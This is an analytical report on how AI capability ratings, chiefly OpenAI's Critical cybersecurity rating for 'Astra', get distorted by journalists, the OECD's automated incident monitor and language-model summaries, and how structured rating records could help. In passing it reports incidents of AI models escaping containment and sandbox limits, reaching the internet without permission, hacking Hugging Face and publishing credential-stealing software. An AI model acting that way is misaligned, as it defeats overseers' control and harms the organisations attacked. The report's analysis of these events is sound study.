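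One of those 36 is a Spanish article about three kinds of job that an OpenAI executive expects to disappear, which has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Two others date from 5 and 7 January 2026, about four weeks after OpenAI's post, although the OECD says it adds articles for only four days. The explanation at the top of the entry is identical to the one for a single article in the Economic Times. The software's explanation for one article includes a harm category "(e)", for other significant harms, which is not in the OECD's definition of a hazard.

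The August summary's phrase "paused development" exaggerates what OpenAI did. OpenAI had paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it wrote that it was doing so to let further development happen safely. The phrase has some basis, since OpenAI reported that many workloads were still paused on 18 August. The exaggeration matters because OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development for a Critical model without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary could believe that OpenAI had already halted development of a model it had not yet rated Critical.

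The same summary attributes the finding to "internal and external assessments". OpenAI mentioned its own evaluations and "expert assessments" but did not say that the experts were external. The software kept the word "may" when describing Astra's abilities, while Axios's report three days later left it out.

The OECD entry for 3 September has the opposite fault. It describes the ability in plain words, but neither its summary nor its explanation mentions the Critical rating or the framework, even though OpenAI put the rating in the second sentence of its launch-day safety overview. A researcher could not use the monitor to find out when a model first reached Critical.

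The software's explanation for labelling the 7 September entry an "incident" is that Astra has led to "significant harms or risks thereof". Including risks removes the difference between an incident and a hazard. The complaint about citations, though only an allegation, might have supported the label on its own, because the OECD counts violations of intellectual property rights as harms. But the explanation relies mainly on Astra's ability to attack computer systems, and it describes no attack.

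None of the four summaries or explanations refers to a system card. A correction would also be hard to make automatically, because o3-mini writes each summary when the entry first goes into the monitor, and the OECD describes no later step for revising it. OECD staff may be able to change an entry by hand, but the December summary kept its original emphasis on risk after the monitor added the January articles.

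### What human editors record

The AI Incident Database was partly inspired by the public catalogue of software flaws that security specialists use. In *Editor's Story*, Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe how the database's editors decide together whether an event is an incident. The editors accept or reject reports using a set of rules that grows as new kinds of case appear.

The AI Incident Database's guide for editors defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. An alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected is an "issue". A rating cannot be an incident, because it involves no harm or near harm, but it might count as an issue if someone alleged that harm would follow. The database separates incidents from issues, while the OECD puts both in one list under different labels.

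The AI Incident Database has an entry involving Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that caused alarm in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic, the model escaped a restricted environment during testing, got onto the internet without permission and sent a message to a researcher. This was at least a near miss, and the editors could describe it without deciding how dangerous the model was in general.

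An entry can be false even after human editing. According to the guide, the database records public allegations and does not judge every factual claim, and editors should make this clear in their wording. They often do so with the word "reportedly". Editors also depend on what the press and developers choose to publish, and can cover only a fraction of it.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by severity and type of risk. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool of this kind that sends two requests to a language model for each incident. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection edited by people. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute about a rating could qualify even if no harm had occurred.

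| Monitor | Who edits | What qualifies | How an entry changes | Do ratings appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Language models | Actual harm, and anything that could plausibly lead to it | Software adds articles; no described step for revising the summary | Yes, as hazards and occasionally as incidents |
| AI Incident Database | People | Alleged harm or near harm; possible future harm as an "issue" | Editors maintain the entry and add reports | Not as incidents |
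| MIT AI Incident Tracker | People select the incidents, a language model classifies them | Whatever the AI Incident Database accepts | Depends on corrections in the original entry and on new classification | Only if the original database includes them |
| AIAAIC | People | Incidents and controversies | Editors revise it by hand | Possibly, if a rating causes a controversy |

### Security-news sites

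Automatic summaries of security news reach a different audience, mainly people who protect company networks. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Astra Model Raises Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (2026) combines material from two secondary sites, Cryptobriefing and Cybersecurity-Insiders. Its main text correctly reports that Astra reached a "Critical" capability level in OpenAI's framework, and its timeline gives the right date, 1 September. However, its list of key points describes the capability level as a "'Critical' cybersecurity risk".

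Like many newspapers, ThreatCluster presented a rating of ability as one of risk, but it did record the rating, the framework and the date. In those respects its page is more useful than the OECD's entry of 3 September. But a reader in a hurry will probably look at the key points first.

Aviatrix, a company that sells network security, went much further. It refers to "the Astra incident" and gives an "attack path analysis" in which Astra exploits an unknown flaw in a critical system and gains administrator access. The analysis resembles OpenAI's trials of Astra but reads like a report of a real attack. A monitor that collected such pages could record a capability as an incident even though nobody had been attacked.

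### One event, many entries

The OECD's front page showed a total of about 19,438 incidents and hazards in late November 2026. This total counts entries, and one announcement can produce several.

Claude Mythos had at least ten entries in the OECD's incident monitor in about a month. Two of them, both dated 8 April, were about the limits on its release. *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (OECD, 2026) says that Anthropic was withholding the model from the public, while *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Global Cybersecurity Concerns* (OECD, 2026) says that technology companies and financial authorities had restricted the release. This contradiction may be why the software did not recognise the two entries as the same story.

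Two days later the OECD added two more entries, *US and UK Regulators Warn Banks of AI Model Mythos' Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) and *US Officials Warn Banks of AI Model 'Mythos' Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Both cover urgent meetings between financial authorities and large banks. Later OECD entries cover the European Central Bank's questions to banks and, in *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026), Japan's attempt to get access to the model. Only one of the ten entries, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), reports an actual intrusion in its summary, by hackers who gained access to Mythos.

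A real incident can also get several entries. The monitor first recorded the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in appeared again two days later in the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), about a bill that would let the US government shut down dangerous models. In September, remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist led to the OECD's *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* (2026). That entry's title refers to an attempted attack and its summary does not name Hugging Face, so a reader could easily take it for a new event.

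The break-in also affected Astra's record. According to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (19 August 2026), OpenAI paused development and testing of its advanced models, "including Astra". The software labelled this an incident because "these AI systems" had already behaved harmfully. Astra had no part in the break-in, as OpenAI has stated, but a search of the monitor for incidents involving Astra would still return this one.

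| Subject | Entries found | Period in 2026 | What the entries cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 10 | 7 April to 8 May | The model's announcement, one case of unauthorised access, and reactions |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 4 | 21 July to 7 September | One break-in, and reactions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5, including one also counted for the break-in | 7 August to 8 September | OpenAI's August statement, the pauses, the release, and later concerns |

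The OECD classifies the last of the Astra entries, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Defeats CAPTCHA, Undermining Web Security* (2026), as a hazard because the model passed all 48 stages of a test that websites use to keep out bots.

Whether the ten Mythos entries are duplicates depends on the purpose of the count. A study of the news would count a warning from the European Central Bank separately from Anthropic's announcement, but a study of how many dangerous models exist would count all ten entries as one model. The OECD's four-day limit widens the gap between these counts, because a dangerous ability can stay in the news for months. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

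### Do counts penalise openness?

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One publishes a "cannot rule out" statement, a determination and a system card, while the other publishes nothing. The monitor could easily record several hazards for the first company and none for the second.

The OECD's incident monitor lists some of OpenAI's own publications and releases as hazards. One is OpenAI's voluntary announcement about Astra in August. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) covers research that OpenAI published with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* covers the release of a model meant to help approved specialists find flaws, although, according to the entry's explanation, developers had fixed the flaws the model found.

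Human editors can't remove this effect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during badly configured tests. The AI Incident Database lists one of these cases under Anthropic's name. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 reportedly published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and stole login details from a security company. The incident belongs in the database, but a company that kept a similar one secret would have fewer incidents on its page. The database does list incidents in which Anthropic was the victim under a separate heading.

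A high count reflects more than a company's honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have more entries partly because their models are more capable and partly because journalists write about them more. Companies without a published safety framework, such as DeepSeek, produce no ratings that a monitor could record as hazards.

The OECD tries to account for the growing volume of news by calculating incidents and hazards as a share of all AI events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reported that the number of incidents was rising while this share remained stable. By November, the front page reported that the share had fallen. Using a share is a sensible way to correct for general interest in AI, but it doesn't correct for some companies disclosing more than others. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyzes shifts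 in media coverage across 14 themes, which is a more cautious use of the data than ranking companies would be.

Before November 2024, the OECD used a different method, which included a program that scored how positive or negative an article's first five sentences were. The OECD is reclassifying the older entries with its current method, so totals for past years may change, complicating comparisons over time.

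### The case for automatic monitors

The strongest argument for automation is the amount of news. Atherton and colleagues marked the AI Incident Database's 500th incident in May 2023. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the total had passed 750 by September 2024, or roughly 16 new incidents a month. The OECD's monitor detects about 30 incidents and hazards a day, though the OECD's method elsewhere gives a figure of around ten. Many of the monitor's entries are duplicates or warnings. At 30 a day, however, it would still add several times as many useful entries each month as the database even if nine in ten were worthless.

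The OECD's monitor also covers countries that English-speaking editors could easily miss. The November entries include deepfakes in Brazil's elections, smart glasses that candidates used to cheat in a Portuguese medical exam, and Estonia's advice against certain chatbots. When the OECD introduced the monitor, it argued that the media reported only a small share of incidents and that governments needed evidence in real time. The monitor processes events daily, when they are one to four days old, which is far quicker than the yearly reports that US states plan to publish.

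Automation also makes classifications easier to check, because the software gives a reason for each one, down to individual articles. The reasons are sometimes poor, but a reader can see from the phrase "or risks thereof" where the September entry on Astra went wrong. If the OECD improves its method, it can also apply the new version to its whole archive, which would take human editors years.

These advantages matter less for ratings than for most other news. A developer usually announces a rating on its own website, with the date and exact wording, before the monitor has processed the first article about it. By contrast, nobody publishes an official notice when criminals use a deepfake, so a monitor that searches the world's press may be the only way to learn of it.

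## What reduces distortion when a rating is passed on?

The most useful evidence comes from comparisons of health press releases with the news stories based on them. Stories usually kept the caution when it was part of the press release's main claim, but most left out a separate caveat. Language models that summarise research also tend to drop its limits, and in one study, instructions to be accurate made this problem worse. A fixed statement of whether a question was still open worked much better in a test on recent models. None of these studies covered capability ratings, and they support some of the remedies below more strongly than others.

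### Health news follows the press release

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. The study counted a statement that went further than the journal article as exaggerated.

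| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals, cells or simulations applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the press releases, though journalists added some of their own. This doesn't prove they copied it, because a press officer and a journalist might independently overstate an exciting result.

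Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern held for causal claims, where 82 per cent of stories exaggerated if the press release did and 16 per cent if it did not. It also held for animal research but disappeared for advice. The researchers suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was poor. For example, if a study linked chocolate to better health and a journalist sensibly warned readers not to overeat it, the warning counted as an exaggeration.

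Caveats follow a similar pattern. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added press releases from leading journals, bringing the total to 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. About one in seven of the relevant press releases contained a caveat. When a press release included one, the odds that the news did too were more than nine times higher, and the press release was no less likely to get coverage.

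### A trial of more careful press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to change the news by changing press releases. Nine British press offices sent them draft releases before publication, and they randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both kinds of suggestion, and the fourth got only an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news items.

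| What the news contained | Press releases with suggestions, compared with those without | Press releases that had the feature when published, compared with those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| An explicit statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

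In the randomised results (middle column), only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. One reason is that many press officers were already writing carefully, which left the trial little difference to detect. In the published press releases, 91 per cent of main claims matched the evidence where the researchers had intended to suggest changes to them, compared with 82 per cent where they had not. The last column shows much larger effects, but it isn't a randomised comparison, so careful press releases may differ from careless ones in other ways.

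The improvement in headlines came almost entirely from the group that got both suggestions, where 62 per cent of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49 to 52 per cent in the other three groups. A cautious claim may work best when an explanation supports it, although the researchers had not designed the trial to be large enough to test the combination.

The most useful result for ratings is that four out of five news stories left out a separate caveat even when the press release contained one. News stories repeated caution more often when it was in the main claim. Among studies that could show only a correlation, 64 per cent of news stories made a cautious main claim when the press release did, compared with 34 per cent when it did not. Some journalists would clearly have been cautious anyway, but this increase of 30 percentage points is still larger than the 19-point increase for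 a separate caveat.

In the trial, 55 per cent of press releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to make their claims match the evidence. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. Press officers may fear that caution will reduce coverage, but that worry hardly applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose new models will get coverage even if the announcement is dull.

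Press offices can also improve without a trial. Before suggesting any changes, Adams and colleagues found explicit caveats in over 30 per cent of draft press releases on observational studies, compared with under 10 per cent in a sample from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reported a decline in overstatement. Offices that join a trial may be unusually willing to change, but the increase at least shows that caveats are practical.

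### How readers understand cautious wording

Bratton and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers did not consistently distinguish between "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with", even though writers usually intend a difference. For their trial, Adams and colleagues therefore sorted claims into only two groups, strong and cautious, and counted "can cause" as strong.

This research was about causes, and readers may treat a label such as "High" or "Critical" differently. But if they read ratings as they read claims about causes, they will notice the difference between "meets" and "may meet" and miss the difference between "cannot rule out" and "treating as". The second difference is important because only "treating as" commits OpenAI to a known set of safeguards. Developers should therefore say plainly whether they have made a decision, rather than rely on readers to infer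 it from the verb.

### Language models also drop the limits

Many people now get a rating from a chatbot, which may never show them the developer's wording. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten language models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals, and collected 4,900 summaries. They looked for three changes:

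- a statement about a specific number of people becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a past result becomes a claim in the present tense
- a description becomes a recommendation

All three could distort a rating. For example, a statement about one version of GPT-6.2 could become a statement about GPT-6.2 in general, or a conclusion from August could appear in the present tense in October.

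ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 medical articles that human experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

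Telling models to avoid inaccuracies increased distortion in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly double those with a simple request for a summary. With ChatGPT-4o, the number of generalised summaries of 100 medical abstracts rose from 65 to 80. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced distortion. The odds were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Ordinary chatbot users can't usually change this setting, but an aggregator or incident monitor that runs a model through an API can.

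*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did. This suggests one cause of distortion, since the models may be less likely to avoid such claims in a summary.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test on news with the BBC and other members. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, including outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly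 because of its sources.

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they aren't neutral judges of them, and the chatbots have changed since 2025. Even so, outdated information is a particular danger for ratings, because a "cannot rule out" statement stays online after the developer has replaced it.

### A fixed answer for open questions

The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of them to be unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. All six leading systems had such a gap, of between 30 and 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgements but had larger gaps, so waiting for better models may not help.

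The models erred mostly by making open questions sound settled. When somebody had already answered a question and Zyskind supplied the papers, the models made clear that the question was settled in 88 to 100 per cent of their ordinary answers. A model might therefore report a determination accurately but still make a "cannot rule out" statement sound more settled than it is.

Zyskind then replaced the free-form answer with a fixed one, built from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. Astra now reported the open status clearly in 95 per cent of cases. This is the strongest evidence here for giving the status of a rating its own field, but it comes from only 40 questions. A fixed answer can also state a wrong judgement clearly. The fixed answer worked for Astra because nearly all the underlying judgements were correct.

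### How far the evidence applies to ratings

In the health studies, researchers could check a press release against an independent standard, the peer-reviewed article. An AI developer writes both the announcement and the system card, so nobody outside the company has approved the text that journalists are supposed to follow. A faithful news report can therefore repeat the developer's mistakes.

Better announcements also won't prevent every error. In their 2014 study, Sumner and colleagues found exaggeration in 10 to 18 per cent of stories whose press releases had none, depending on the kind of claim. OpenAI's December 2025 post referred to High levels of "capability", but several headline writers changed this to "risk". There is more room for improvement in the misleading title of OpenAI's August post on Astra.

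In one respect, ratings should be easier to report than health research, because a rating has only a few possible levels and statuses, while a medical finding can have any number of qualifications. A developer could state a rating's level and status in one sentence.

### State the status in the same sentence as the level

The simplest proposal is for developers to use the same few terms every time. They could classify a model as below a threshold, undecided, treated as meeting the threshold as a precaution, or determined to meet it. Zyskind's results support this for machine summaries, and the research on causal phrases suggests that human readers also need clearly different terms.

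Writing the terms would take little effort, but persuading competitors to adopt the same ones would take time. The main objection is that fixed terms hide differences. OpenAI treated both GPT-5 and Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although Astra's test results were much stronger. A company could also prefer "undecided" because it brings fewer obligations. Both problems already exist. A short note could explain how strong the evidence was, and a standard term would at least make it obvious how long a company had remained undecided.

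The status should also appear in the sentence that gives the level, because most journalists drop a caveat that stands alone. Word order may matter too. If OpenAI had written "Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity, although we have not decided", an editor could cut the second half and lose the most important point. "We have not decided whether Astra is Critical in cybersecurity" is harder to shorten into something false. These studies did not test word order, so this is only a reasonable guess.

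Stating uncertainty takes only a few extra words, but developers could start to hedge everything to protect themselves in case a rating turns out to be wrong. Adams and colleagues avoided this problem by recommending strong wording wherever the evidence was strong. By the same rule, OpenAI was right to write on 1 September that Astra "meets" the threshold, and adding "may" would also have distorted the rating.

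### Record changes and link to the original

OpenAI already keeps dated change logs for some system cards, but its entries describe a change without quoting the old text. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), researchers at the software company Red Hat, propose a more detailed log in *Blueprints of Trust*. Their example is a log for an imaginary health chatbot that users have tricked into giving dangerous medical advice. Each entry has a version number, a date, the type of change and a summary. The latest entry, which records the fix, also lists the affected parts of the card and an identifier for the hazard.

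Their example log also falls short. It skips from version 1.0 to 1.2 without explanation, and it links to an internal incident report that customers presumably can't open. A log for ratings should number its entries without gaps, quote the old and new wording, and separate rating changes from other changes. Otherwise a new rating can end up under "added an appendix", as it did for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

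None of the studies above measured whether change logs reduce errors. Keeping a log takes staff time, and the main objection is that trivial entries can make important ones hard to find. That risk is small if the log covers only ratings, because developers rarely change them.

Linking to the developer's own statement takes even less effort. Links help software most, since language models can often catch mistakes if they have the original. Zyskind found that models recognised most of their own overstatements about related papers when he asked them to check the full texts separately. An incident monitor could likewise check its summary against a developer's post before publishing. However, few human readers will follow a link, and a developer can edit the linked page. Linking to a dated copy solves only the second problem.

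### Machine-readable records

A machine-readable record stores each fact in a labelled field, so software can copy it without interpreting a paragraph. Illinois will soon require this format for risk summaries, though it doesn't prescribe the fields. Sidhpurwala and colleagues publish a card template that specifies them. They want developers to generate most of a card automatically while building a system, check it against the template, sign it digitally and convert it into a readable page. A company could also block a release if the card lacked required information.

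Automation would keep routine details such as version numbers up to date. But a determination depends on human judgement, so somebody would still have to enter the status by hand, which is a small job for a company that has just spent weeks testing the model.

Detailed records could help attackers, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues say developers can publish the design, the test methods and the general hazards while sharing exact attack methods only through trusted channels. This seems sufficient for ratings, because an attacker would learn nothing from "Critical, determined on 1 September" that OpenAI had not already announced.

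A more serious objection is that software spreads mistakes quickly. If a developer enters the wrong version, every database that copies the record will be wrong within hours, and the error will look official. The developer therefore needs a way to withdraw a record, and databases need to check for withdrawals.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built *Evaluation Cards*, a public system of this kind for test scores. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Unlike the STREAM checklist, which is meant to get developers to report more, Evaluation Cards collect what developers and others have already published and show readers what is missing.

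Each score has a path with five levels, which are the family of tests, any collection the test belongs to, the test itself, the part of it that the model took and the scoring method. Two scores with the same label but different paths are therefore not directly comparable. Each card also gives four kinds of information:

| Information | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the report includes the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test |
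| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks the test carries |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or organisations differ by more than 5 per cent |

Researchers see the names of the missing settings, while other readers see a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This is a good way to write for both audiences from one set of facts.

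The cards show that people can rarely check a score. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the results differed by more than the limit in 94 of 181 groups. GPT-5's published scores on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers disclosed none.

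To handle confusing model names, the system also treats a dated version of GPT-4o as part of the GPT-4o family but keeps the date and original name. A similar rule would help with GPT-6.2, whose versions have different ratings. In the researchers' own check, the system matched 98.3 per cent of model names correctly but only 77.4 per cent of benchmark names, so it can still attach a result to the wrong test.

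Rebuilding the whole collection takes under 20 minutes on an ordinary server with four processors. Getting people to supply information is harder. The cards have a field for whether a model or test is current, deprecated or replaced, which a reader of an old rating needs to know, but nobody had filled it in for any benchmark.

The main objection, which Reuel and colleagues raise themselves, is that a developer could use the cards for "safetywashing" by presenting a complete card as proof of a good test, although completeness measures only the documentation. The researchers refuse to assign grades for this reason, but they accept that people may still misread the cards. They have not yet systematically studied how well the cards work for users. One interviewee said the cards saved a great deal of time, but this isn't evidence that readers make fewer mistakes.

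Evaluation Cards also don't address whether a score meets a safety threshold, because the researchers think this depends on the context. The cards could show where Astra's cybersecurity scores came from, but not whether OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical. A rating therefore needs its own record, which could link to the card for each test.

### Astra's rating as two records

The table restates OpenAI's statements of 7 August and 1 September 2026 as records. "OpenAI to add" marks details that the company is best placed to supply.

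| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Astra, unreleased; OpenAI to add the exact version | Astra, unreleased; OpenAI to add the exact version |
| Category | Cybersecurity capability | Cybersecurity capability |
| Level | Critical, the higher of two levels in the April 2025 framework | Critical, the higher of two levels in the April 2025 framework |
| Status | Undecided: OpenAI cannot rule it out | Determined: Astra meets the threshold |
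| Date | Concluded on 6 August 2026, published on 7 August | Published on 1 September 2026; OpenAI to add the date of the decision |
| Safeguards during testing | OpenAI to add | Reduced: the main results come from the setting for approved defenders |
| Who decided | OpenAI; company to add which body | OpenAI; company to add which body |
| Source | *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* | *Path to Astra* |

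Both records have the same category and level, and the important change is in the status. A database that stored only "Astra, cybersecurity, Critical" would have had the same entry on both dates. The first record should stay online with a prominent link to the second, since deleting it would hide what OpenAI knew in August.

Software could turn each record into a sentence without using a language model to summarise it. The first record would become "On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had not decided whether Astra was Critical in cybersecurity but could not rule it out." The second would become "On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity."

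Each field would help an editor catch a different mistake. Some of the examples below concern other models, which would need their own records.

| Field | An error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Model version | Business Today gave GPT-6 Cyber the earlier High rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Category | Babu's headline in December 2025 turned a capability into a risk |
| Level | ABP Live treated "High" as an ordinary adjective |
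| Status | Axios wrote in August that Astra had "reached" critical abilities |
| Date | TechRadar dated the Critical finding to August |
| Safeguards during testing | PYMNTS assumed that anyone could get what vetted security teams could |
| Who decided | The OECD's monitor credited the August finding partly to "external" assessments |
| Source | An executive in Infosecurity Magazine attributed what was probably a journalist's wording to OpenAI |

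The "who decided" field would expose the OECD's mistake only if OpenAI filled it in with enough detail. If the entry were just "OpenAI", readers couldn't rule out that outside experts took part, or know whether the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or both made the decision.

A record would make checking much faster. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each press release with its journal article and news stories. With a record, an editor writing a clause about Astra could check the status and date in under a minute. The editor would still have to look, though, and the journalists who got Astra wrong in August could already have checked OpenAI's post.

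Complete records could also make a weak rating look rigorous. For example, OpenAI could fill in every field for Astra without explaining how many hardened systems count as "many". And the fields would not cover some errors, such as the OECD monitor's exaggerated claim that OpenAI had "paused development" of Astra. Catching that error would require another field for what the developer did in response.

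Records could help even when a developer has not issued a rating, as with the new models that OpenAI was planning for in December 2025. If developers published a record for every rating, a journalist who searched for those models would have found no record, and so would have had good reason not to write that they "pose" a high risk.
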